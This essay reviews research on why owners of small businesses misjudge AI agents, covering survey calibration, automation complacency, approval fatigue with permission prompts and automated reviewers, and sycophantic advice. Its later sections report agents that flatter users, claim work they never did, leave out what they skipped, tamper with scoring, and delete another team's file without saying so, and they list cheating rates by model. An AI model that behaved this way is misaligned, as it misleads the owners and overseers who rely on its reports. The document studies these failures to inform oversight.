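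People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one in which freelance developers wrote a simple web server with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They finished 56% faster than developers without it, but guessed that it had made them about 35% faster.

In both trials, people guessed that AI had helped them moderately. They guessed a 20% gain in the trial where AI caused a 19% loss, and a 35% gain in the trial where the true gain was 56%. Moore and Healy's theory predicts this pattern for people who are unsure how well they did. Two trials with different people and tools are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, owners would tend to overrate agents on jobs the agents do badly and underrate them on jobs they do well.

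METR's first trial is now mainly useful as evidence about judgment, because the developers mostly used older models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newcomers took an estimated 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because the people keenest on AI avoided the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they might have to do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. Trials that can take AI away therefore include too few people who believe in it, which is the opposite of the bias in surveys of an agent's users.

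The developers' forecasts had some value. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the follow-up in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI sped up jobs by 12% where developers had expected it to help a lot, compared with 6% across all jobs. An owner may likewise be better at judging which jobs suit her agent than at judging how well it does them. That would help her decide which jobs to delegate first, but not how many to delegate.

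AI tools have improved a lot since then. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. But a developer who now says AI saves her time is probably right, even if she misjudges how much.

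A shop owner might judge an agent's failures better than the developers judged time, because a refund to the wrong customer is a more definite event than a slow afternoon. She might also judge them worse, because the developers could have checked their impressions with a clock, and she has no equivalent for errors she never sees.

### What people report about AI at work

In a later survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers, including 48 founders and managers, estimated how AI affected their work in early 2026. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

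AI can speed up work by more than it increases the work's value, because people use it for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR's example is a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that doesn't matter much to the project. The shop owner's delegation rule could overstate her savings in the same way. If half the time her agent saves is on reports she would never have written herself, the saving on a successful task is worth $10 instead of $20. If a failure costs $5,000, the highest failure rate she can accept falls from about 0.4% to 0.2%, so she can delegate too much even if she knows exactly how often the agent fails.

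METR has reasons to think these answers are too high. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group it examined, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Respondents at startups and those who used AI most tended to report larger gains. They may have benefited more, or they may have used AI more because they had a higher opinion of it.

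Surveys by companies that sell AI or business software are weaker still as evidence about owners' calibration. Suppose 100 owners buy an agent, and the 20 who have an expensive failure all cancel. If the vendor then surveys its remaining customers, it could truthfully report that none of them had such a failure. Vendors also tend to ask whether AI saves time or helps a business grow, and seldom check the answers against records. OpenAI's and Gusto's figures are useful for measuring how many owners use AI, but not whether those owners know how often it goes wrong.

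### Confidence without understanding

The study by Ma and colleagues shows how someone can be satisfied with an agent's work without being able to judge it. They gave the 20 professionals an AI agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. They stated in the instructions that the data did not record who had left.

In the researchers' own tests, an agent left to itself would use the available data to invent a substitute for the missing information, then use the same data to predict that substitute. The resulting model seemed to be more than 90% accurate but had learned nothing about who leaves. If a shop owner with no records of returns asked an agent which customers will return their coats, the agent might likewise label everyone who bought two sizes as a returner, then report that buying two sizes predicts returns almost perfectly.

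Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw. Participants who had trusted agents more before the session were much more confident in their results (a rank correlation of 0.68) and rated themselves as more successful (0.45). Their work was no more complete or valid than anyone else's, but many owners will have only their own impression of the work to judge it by.

Expertise helped people understand what they had built, but applying it took time. The eight experts averaged 51% on questions about their work, compared with 22% for the ten novices who got far enough to be scored. Two experts and no novices noticed the circular reasoning in their models. But the novices' work was more complete, by about 15 percentage points. Two designers with little data-science experience completed everything the task required but scored zero on understanding. A shop owner who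 judges her agent by whether it delivers a finished report would have been satisfied with both designers' work.

Expertise did not make up for failing to look at the agents' work. One expert gave the whole job to three further agents, ignored their intermediate work and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers far more people, across about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. An AI model read each session and rated both the user's expertise at the task and the outcome. Novices had at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% to 92% for users of intermediate skill or above, so novices failed outright about two and a half times as often. On a stricter measure, which required evidence such as a passed test, novices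 succeeded in 15% of sessions and the others in 28% to 33%.

A beginner who asks an experienced friend how well the agent works could therefore get an honest answer and still expect far too few failures, because she assumes that her results will resemble her friend's. She can make this mistake without being vain.

The way expertise was rated may explain part of the gap. The AI model rated users partly by whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them, so a competent person could be rated a novice because a session went badly. Anthropic also could not see whether problems with the work appeared afterward. If novices miss more hidden errors, as they did in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, their true disadvantage could be larger than the measured gap.

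Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not of computers. People outside software jobs had verified success in 26% of sessions, compared with 30% for people in software jobs. The clothing seller may therefore do well when she has an agent write a program that applies her returns policy, because she knows the policy and its exceptions, but she would be a novice if she asked it to draft a lease.

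### People who hold back

Many people are wary of agents. Even the founders in the Harvard study, who had more reason than most to be enthusiastic, rated AI working alone as the least likely way to handle customer service. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI about tasks from nine areas of life and work. They were more willing to automate travel and communication than professional work or health care. They often wanted the AI to do much of a task while they stayed involved or kept the final decision. Those who trusted the agent more wanted more automation, as one would expect if optimists are more likely to delegate.

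The students in *Assistant or Actor?* were especially wary of an agent that sent emails. All 20 objected that it had sent a message to a professor without showing it to them first, although most thought the message was adequate. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The researchers use the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but wishes it had asked. Afterward, 18 of the 20 rated the agent riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and nine would have used it only for low-risk personal tasks.

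In Anthropic's data, when a session ran into visible problems, novices abandoned it without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Some of them may have given up on an agent that could have finished the job with better instructions. An owner who gives up on a capable agent after one bad refund would be trusting it too little.

This is good evidence that people don't hand everything to agents without thinking, but weaker evidence that they know how often agents fail. A student who wants to approve every email may want control over what goes out under her name, whatever she thinks of the agent's accuracy. Low use of agents by small businesses is also hard to interpret, since an owner without one may distrust agents or may not have had time to set one up.

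People also don't always delegate the way they say they would. Ma and colleagues asked the professionals before and after the task how much control a person should keep, and compared the answers with recordings of each session. The professionals' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. Founders and students who say they want a person to keep the final decision may mean it, but an owner with orders to pack may still approve the agent's work without reading it.

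## Why do owners stop checking an agent that keeps succeeding?

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Aviation researchers worried about it decades before shop owners used AI agents. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes NASA's manual for classifying aviation incidents, which describes complacency as "self-satisfaction" that may leave a pilot less watchful because he assumes, without good reason, that all is well.

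Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Suppose the agent advises the woman who sells outdoor clothing to refuse a refund because the customer has worn the jacket. She shows automation bias if she looks at the case and follows the advice, even though the customer's photo shows the tags still on. If the agent refuses the refund overnight and she never opens the log, her mistake is complacency. An owner who only consults an agent mainly risks automation bias, while one who delegates risks complacency as well.

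### Watching the gauges

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiments to show that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges and corrected faults. The system missed some faults, which the participants had to catch.

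The team's 1992 report gives the details for 24 participants. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, the pointer on a gauge drifted away from its normal position. If the system detected the fault, a red light came on and the system fixed it within four seconds. If it didn't, the light stayed green and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. For half of the participants, the system caught the same number of faults in every block, 14 for some and 9 for the rest. For the other half, the number alternated between 14 and 9. The researchers told all the participants that the system was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

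In the first ten minutes, the difference between the two groups' detection rates was small enough to be chance. In every later block, people with the steady system caught fewer of the faults their system missed than people with the changeable system did. After the fourth block, the group with the changeable system caught more than 80% of these faults, while the other group's detection rate stayed low. When the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes, people who had used the steady system improved but still did worse than the others.

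People became complacent with the steady system whether it was good or bad. Those whose system missed seven faults in sixteen did no better at catching them than those whose system missed two. The researchers suggest that people form an early opinion of a machine and stop revising it if nothing changes. The comparison involved only a few people in each group, so it could have missed a real difference. But if the result holds, owners could become complacent even about an agent that isn't very good, such as one that gets a few refunds wrong every week at a steady rate.

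Missing a fault had no consequences for participants because the simulator corrected it after ten seconds, so a shop owner has more reason to stay alert. But her job is also harder. Anyone who looks at a drifting pointer can see that something is wrong, but a $62 refund looks the same whether or not the customer was entitled to it.

The effect disappeared when watching the gauges was the participants' only task, and they caught faults very efficiently whether or not the system was steady. In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency arises when other work competes for a person's attention. A small operator is nearly always in that position, because she bought the agent to free herself for other work.

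Parasuraman and Manzey also found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Resolving to be more careful is therefore unlikely to help an owner much, though training with deliberate failures may work better than ordinary practice.

### Forgetting how to do the job

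An owner who does notice a problem may have lost the ability to deal with it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about operators of chemical plants and power stations. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

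Skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched the controls for a year may have become a beginner again. She also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation, and she starts without a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

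Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can stay alert for a rare event for only about half an hour. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks.

The clothing seller would probably miss small errors first. After a year of letting the agent set prices, she would still notice a $250 coat listed at $25, but she might not notice one listed at $210 when every competitor charges $240, because she would no longer know their prices. If the agent stopped working in the week before Christmas, she would have to price several hundred items without that knowledge.

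Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. Some small operators already lack them. Generative AI seems to have attracted founders who have never managed a business, and a founder who gives pricing to an agent on her first day has no pricing experience to fall back on.

Bainbridge's evidence came mostly from industrial control, which depends heavily on timing and practised manual skill. Commercial judgment may fade more slowly, and an owner can look up a competitor's price in a minute. The more likely problem is that the owner doesn't realise she needs to check.

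### One dangerous command

Many agents try to keep their users involved by asking permission before they take an action, and a long job can produce hundreds of these approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Anthropic then tested how well people screen these requests, in an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to use Anthropic's coding agent in a specially built test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The swap changed only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous could happen if the tester approved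 it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. An automated reviewer, a separate AI that checked each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). About 17% of testers who met the command early in a session refused it, compared with only about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's block rate did not change with session length.

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the commands it missed were also harder for people to catch. An owner who adds her own approval to an automated check may be getting less extra protection than she thinks.

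The fall from 17% to 5% may reflect complacency or tiredness, but it may also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who had got through 50 prompts by then may already have been the fastest clickers. Complacency or tiredness would also explain only a small part of the result, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session. They may have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from their ordinary work, or failed to recognise the danger.

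They also had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs. Someone whose own customer records were at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, they were professionals and knew someone was evaluating them, neither of which is true of a shop owner approving refunds on her phone.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment to explain why it was making automated review the default, and an agent that doesn't stop for permission can do more of the work that Anthropic charges for. The 89% also covers only dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would score 100% and be useless, so the figure means little without the share of harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but its testers' results make that advice less reassuring.

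Even with these reservations, real users could catch several times more than 13.6% of dangerous requests and still miss most of them. With an agent that errs on 1% of tasks, the clothing seller lost about $10 a task because she caught four errors in ten when she thought she caught nine. If she catches only one in twenty, as the testers did late in their sessions, she loses about $28 a task.

### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

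In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve them by reflex. The approval rate alone isn't enough evidence for that, because a perfectly attentive person would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless.

But there is other evidence that people don't read permission prompts. For *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), researchers questioned 16 people before testing a new permission system on them. Only three said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that users may keep approving requests out of fatigue, so a system that treats those approvals as a lasting preference could give an agent powers its user never meant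 to grant.

Users also remove the prompts. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. By June 2026, nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were so broad that the agent could run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) shows the consequences. It analyzes 290 reports about agents and files, and the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had not made clear what the action would do.

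Careful reading helps little when a prompt doesn't show everything it authorizes. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A shop owner asked to approve "Process today's returns?" would face the same problem, since it could cover three refunds or three hundred.

People seem to pay more attention to plans. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole job, users reject it 39% of the time. They may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger either. But it does show that the people who approve nearly every prompt are willing to disagree with the agent. Plans come up less often than prompts and are usually about something the user has an opinion on. The clothing seller might approve forty refunds in a row without reading them and then spend ten minutes rewriting the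 agent's plan for a winter sale.

### How little a clean record proves

An owner could reply that she stopped reading the prompts because the agent had earned it. How much it has earned depends on the number of tasks. If an agent's failure rate is q and tasks fail independently of one another, then

P(no failures in n tasks) = (1 − q)^n

An agent that fails 1% of the time, more than twice the rate the owner can tolerate, still has a 37% chance of making its first hundred decisions without a failure.

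To see which failure rates a clean record does rule out, statisticians often look for the rate at which a run that clean would happen only one time in 20. Setting (1 − q)^n to 0.05 and solving for q gives roughly

q = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Clean tasks in a row | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at ten tasks a day |
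|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 5 days |
| 100 | 3% | 10 days |
| 300 | 1% | 1 month |
| 750 | 0.4% | 2½ months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 months |

The clothing seller breaks even at a failure rate of about 0.4%. To rule out a rate that loses her money, she would need about 750 tasks without a failure, which would take two and a half months. The flight-simulator participants became less watchful after about 20 minutes. She will probably feel sure of her agent well before it has completed 750 tasks.

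A good agent could easily fall short of this standard. One that fails on 0.1% of tasks is well worth using, but it has only a 47% chance of completing 750 tasks without a failure. If it fails once, she needs about 1,200 tasks in all to rule out a failure rate above 0.4%.

She needs much less evidence if she already knows how reliable agents in general are. Suppose half of the agents on sale fail on 1% of refunds and half fail on 0.1%. The average failure rate is 0.55%, too high for her to delegate to an untested agent. After about 80 clean refunds, the chance that she has one of the better agents rises to two in three, and the expected failure rate drops just below 0.4%. Delegating then starts to pay on average, but there is still a one in three chance that she has one of the worse agents, which would lose her an average of about $30 a task. In practice, she is unlikely to know how the agents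 on sale compare.

This assumes she hears about every failure. If a customer receives $40 too much and keeps quiet, the record still looks clean. If she learns of only half the failures, she needs about 1,500 apparently clean tasks to get the same assurance.

### When the job or the agent changes

The record also covers only the work the agent has done. Suppose 700 of her 750 tasks were ordinary refunds and 50 were awkward ones, such as late returns or orders with a missing item. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.4% for all 750 tasks, but 6% for the awkward ones. If a holiday rush brings in more awkward returns, the agent's failure rate could rise sharply even if the agent stays the same. The customers can change too, as with Anthropic's vending machines.

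Failures may not be independent either. An agent that has misunderstood the returns policy on sale items will get every one of those refunds wrong. Her 750 clean tasks would not reveal this if she had never held a sale.

Most owners also rent their agents from a vendor, which can replace the model or change its instructions at any time. Anthropic's August article also compares the company's agent with OpenAI's, using the versions available on 17 July. By the time the article came out three weeks later, OpenAI had released a new version of the component being compared, and Anthropic added a footnote warning that this could change the results. In three weeks, the clothing seller's agent completes about 210 tasks, which is enough to rule out a failure rate above 1.4% but not one above 0.4%, so an update could make her evidence out of date before she has collected enough of it.

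Newer versions are usually better, so she doesn't have to start again from nothing. But even a small chance of a bad update matters a lot when failures are expensive. Suppose she has somehow established that her agent fails on 0.1% of refunds, and the vendor then updates it. If there is a one in five chance that the new version fails on 2% of them, her expected failure rate rises to 0.48%, which is too high for her to delegate refunds. It would be sensible for her to check closely for a few weeks after any update. But by then she may have been out of the habit for months, and she might not even know about the update.

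### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and sum up their view as "oversight degrades the overseer".

They argue that an agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than its user can read them while she is also trying to get her own job done. She therefore relies on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. Because she does less of the work herself, she loses, or never acquires, the knowledge she would need to spot a mistake. Companies may also use people's approvals to train their agents. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could reward agents for producing smooth summaries, which would make mistakes even harder to see.

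Some of these steps have better evidence than others. Decades of automation research support the claim that attention fades, and the Anthropic experiment points the same way. But attention should recover after a break, while lost skill may not. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lost skill comes mainly from studies of people using AI, such as one that found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent, and a brain measurement doesn't show that someone has become worse at catching errors. Mitchell and colleagues raise the training loop as a possibility, but they have no experiment of their own showing that it happens.

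The slogan also seems wrong about the cause. In their account, people lose skill because they no longer do the work. An owner who delegated pricing and never looked at it again would presumably forget more than one who reviewed it every Friday. It would be more accurate to say that delegation degrades the overseer and that light oversight doesn't prevent it.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people pages to judge, whereas people are expected to authorise each action an agent takes, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. The first reply is convincing, but the second is less so because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less oversight. They do, however, cite research in which better reasoning made models more likely to invent or misuse tools.

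### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that overseeing agents does not simply wear people down until they become passive. In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. But users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience. Those with around ten sessions did so in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

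Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and intervene when it goes off course. The trend among Anthropic's own staff was different but also encouraging. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

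The rise in interruptions does not necessarily show good oversight. People who turn off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it instead. Interruptions would therefore increase somewhat even if people's vigilance stayed the same. Only about a third of interruptions supplied a correction or missing technical information. In 17% of them, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough help to carry on alone.

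The experienced users are also unusual. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 averaged about five a day. People who gave up after an agent wrecked their files would not have reached 750 sessions.

Most importantly for a shop owner, people can interrupt an agent only while they are watching it. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, short enough for a programmer to watch, but the clothing seller is asleep when her agent issues refunds. Interruptions are also weak evidence about hidden errors, which programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues often missed while feeling confident.

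Anthropic's February article describes its product's users as active supervisors, while its August article describes many users of the same product as clicking by reflex. Both can be true, since a person can click through forty prompts without paying attention and still stop an agent that is obviously rewriting the wrong file. Both articles also support having fewer prompts, which suits Anthropic because it wants its agents to work for longer without stopping.

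### When checking less makes sense

Some of this decline in checking is sensible. If the clothing seller has good reason to think her agent errs on only 0.1% of refunds, and she catches four errors in ten, a five-minute check isn't worth her time. If the agent is ordering winter stock and an error would cost $20,000, the same check, at the same error and catch rates, saves $8 on average for $3.30 of her time, so she should keep doing it.

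A person who reduces checking for good reasons would therefore do so selectively, and many people say they do. Salerno and colleagues' participants said their scrutiny depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was, how much time they had and the possible consequences of an action. Dissanayake and colleagues heard much the same from 12 regular AI users they interviewed before their experiment. One said they would not directly use the AI's output for high-priority work, and others said they cared less about low-stakes tasks.

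In practice, they are less selective than they say they are. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command along with everything else, even though it was supposed to be obvious. Salerno and colleagues also describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of those that exceeded its authority. Among businesses that build agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks are not always the risky ones, and approving each of a thousand steps is impractical, but a shopkeeper who watched her agent correct spelling and left it alone to negotiate with suppliers would be supervising the less important task.

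People may not notice that they have stopped checking. Some of the 12 interviewees stopped deliberately, including one who said that once the system was doing a good job, "I can offload this." But another admitted that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly," and a third realized they had stopped checking only when the AI cited an article that did not exist. Several kept prompting and approving throughout, so they would have looked busy to an observer, but they cared only whether the final result seemed to work.

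Even when an owner's decision to check less is sensible, the calculation behind it leaves out the information she loses about how often the agent makes errors. Suppose the agent gets 1% of 300 tasks wrong each month, or three tasks. While she checks everything and catches four errors in ten, she sees about one a month. If she stops checking and hears only of the one error in ten that a customer complains about, she sees about one every three months. The agent's error rate hasn't changed, but to her the agent seems much more reliable, which gives her even less reason to start checking again.

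## Can an agent's own behaviour make its owner overconfident?

An owner who reads everything an agent writes can still trust it too much. The agent may have praised a plan that deserved criticism, presented weak advice as fluently as good advice, or reported a job as finished when it wasn't. Reading this output could make the owner more confident than someone who never opened the log.

### Agreeing with the owner

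A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026), a review of 112 studies, cites a test by Cheng and colleagues in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is partly because developers train models to give answers users prefer, and users like agreement. The wording of a question also affects the answer. If the woman who sells outdoor clothing asks why her customers will love a $400 parka, the agent will probably list reasons. If she asks whether they would buy one, it is more likely to tell her that few of them have ever spent more than $250.

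Flattery also makes people think better of the model. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier account of the research by Cheng and colleagues, reports that people rated a sycophantic model higher on capability, reliability and integrity. In both experiments, they also rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. An owner who tries two agents for a week may therefore keep the one that flatters her.

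An AI's agreement can mislead even someone who reasons carefully. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) compares evidence drawn from the world as it is, p(d | true process), with evidence that a sycophantic AI draws from the world as the user imagines it, p(d | h*), where d is the evidence and h* is the user's hypothesis. A user who mistakes the second kind of evidence for the first becomes more confident in h* whether or not it is true.

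Suppose the clothing seller thinks there is a 50% chance that her customers want the parka. If they do, 80% of their comments about expensive coats will be favourable, and if they don't, 40% will be. She asks her agent for five typical comments, and it picks five favourable ones. If she mistakes these for a random sample, correct arithmetic will make her 97% sure, because each favourable comment doubles the odds and five raise them from even to 32 to 1. But this agent would have found five favourable comments whether or not her customers wanted the parka, so they are no evidence of demand and she should still be at 50%.

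In one experiment, people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. When an AI gave them examples that fit their guesses, they were less likely to find the rule and more confident in their answers. People who saw random sequences that obeyed the true rule encountered numbers that contradicted their guesses.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a study in which people discussed their opinions with one of four versions of an AI, ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly between versions. Discussing an opinion with an AI may make people more confident in it even if the AI doesn't flatter them. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary version, but the overall test of such decreases was inconclusive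 (p = 0.056). People also rated the objective version as less respectful, which gives companies a reason not to sell it.

The two results may differ because the number task had a right answer that the AI's examples concealed, while the discussions were about opinions. A business plan involves both, since whether a parka is stylish is a matter of opinion, but the owner will eventually find out how many she sells.

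None of these experiments was about founders judging their own businesses, and the evidence on founders is more limited than the review's conclusions might suggest. Lu and colleagues cite surveys in which entrepreneurs who use generative AI are more confident that they can launch a business. That confidence may be justified, and confident people may be keener to use AI. Lu and colleagues also cite research by D'Angelo and colleagues, who found that entrepreneurs' assumptions about their ideas shaped how they used AI, and that its answers then reinforced those assumptions. This is direct evidence that founders get agreement from AI. But to argue that this makes founders overconfident, Lu and colleagues rely on studies of other people, and they say only that repeated affirmation "may inflate" founders' confidence. Nobody in those studies compared founders' forecasts with their results before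 and after they consulted an AI.

Lu and colleagues also suggest that AI creates an "illusion of readiness", in which a founder with a polished website launches before she has arranged suppliers. They cite the rise in abandoned solo products on Product Hunt as consistent with this, but nearly all solo products there went without updates even before ChatGPT.

### Good writing and bad advice

AI can write up a poor idea as neatly as a good one, so good writing is a much weaker sign of good judgment in an AI than in a person. Readers tend to take it as a sign of good judgment because a person who writes a clear and detailed plan has usually thought about it. Krupp and colleagues, cited by Lu and colleagues, found that people solving problems with AI accepted more than half of its incorrect answers as correct. Asking the AI to defend an answer may not help. Randazzo and colleagues, also cited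 by Lu and colleagues, observed that when professionals checked an AI's work, it tried to persuade them to accept its first answer and argued harder as they pushed back.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment on AI advice with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as fast-food joints, poultry farms and internet cafés. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The researchers gave about half the owners, chosen at random, a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp. The others received business guides, which only one participant mentioned afterwards. The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions, explaining the benefits of each and how to carry it out.

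Over the next two months, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit on average. But the published version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made owners whose businesses were doing poorly at the start do nearly 10% worse, while those who were doing well "may have benefited by over 15%". The 2024 analysis found strong evidence for the loss among weaker performers (p = 0.007) and weaker evidence for the gain among stronger ones (p = 0.07).

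Otis and colleagues searched the messages for an explanation. Weaker and stronger performers asked similar questions and got similar advice. A program trained to guess an owner's group from her questions was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The groups differed in which suggestions they followed. Among weaker performers, 39% of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and those with it were about 12 percentage points more likely to do so. Stronger performers more often described specific changes they had worked out with the AI. One found an alternative source of power for blackouts, and another rented out gaming accessories in an internet café.

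Advice to lower prices sounds sensible for any shop. If the clothing seller pays $150 for a coat and sells it for $250, she makes $100. A 10% discount leaves her $75, so she has to sell a third more coats to make the same money. Whether she will depends on her customers, and the assistant had only what owners typed into WhatsApp. An agent connected to her sales records would have more information.

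The experiment fits the idea that polished advice misleads owners, since the assistant explained the benefits of every suggestion, good or bad, and weaker performers seem to have been worse at choosing between them. But Otis and colleagues did not ask owners how much they trusted the advice. Weaker performers may have doubted it and cut prices anyway because that was the only change they could afford. The researchers had planned to compare stronger and weaker performers, but their comparison of which advice people followed was exploratory.

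These owners consulted an AI, so they still decided what to do. An agent that acted on its own suggestions would take that choice away, which might help owners who choose badly and hurt those who choose well.

### Reports that leave things out

An agent can also mislead its owner about its own work. Mittal and colleagues sorted failures described in Reddit posts, and about one in ten was an agent reporting something it had never done. But an agent can mislead its owner even when its report is true. Suppose the clothing seller asks her agent to match the prices of three competitors. One competitor's website is down, so the agent matches the other two and reports that it has updated the prices. It has, but she now believes that her prices match all three.

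Researchers have better figures on cheating, in which an agent takes a shortcut that only looks like success. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating as going outside the scope of the task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the company counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect.

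In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion. The clothing seller's agent could similarly clear space in her photo library by deleting pictures that her advertisements still use. She would see the free space at once, but not the broken advertisements.

The results in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* are averages over 25 scenarios. This table gives some of them, including the lowest and the highest.

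| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

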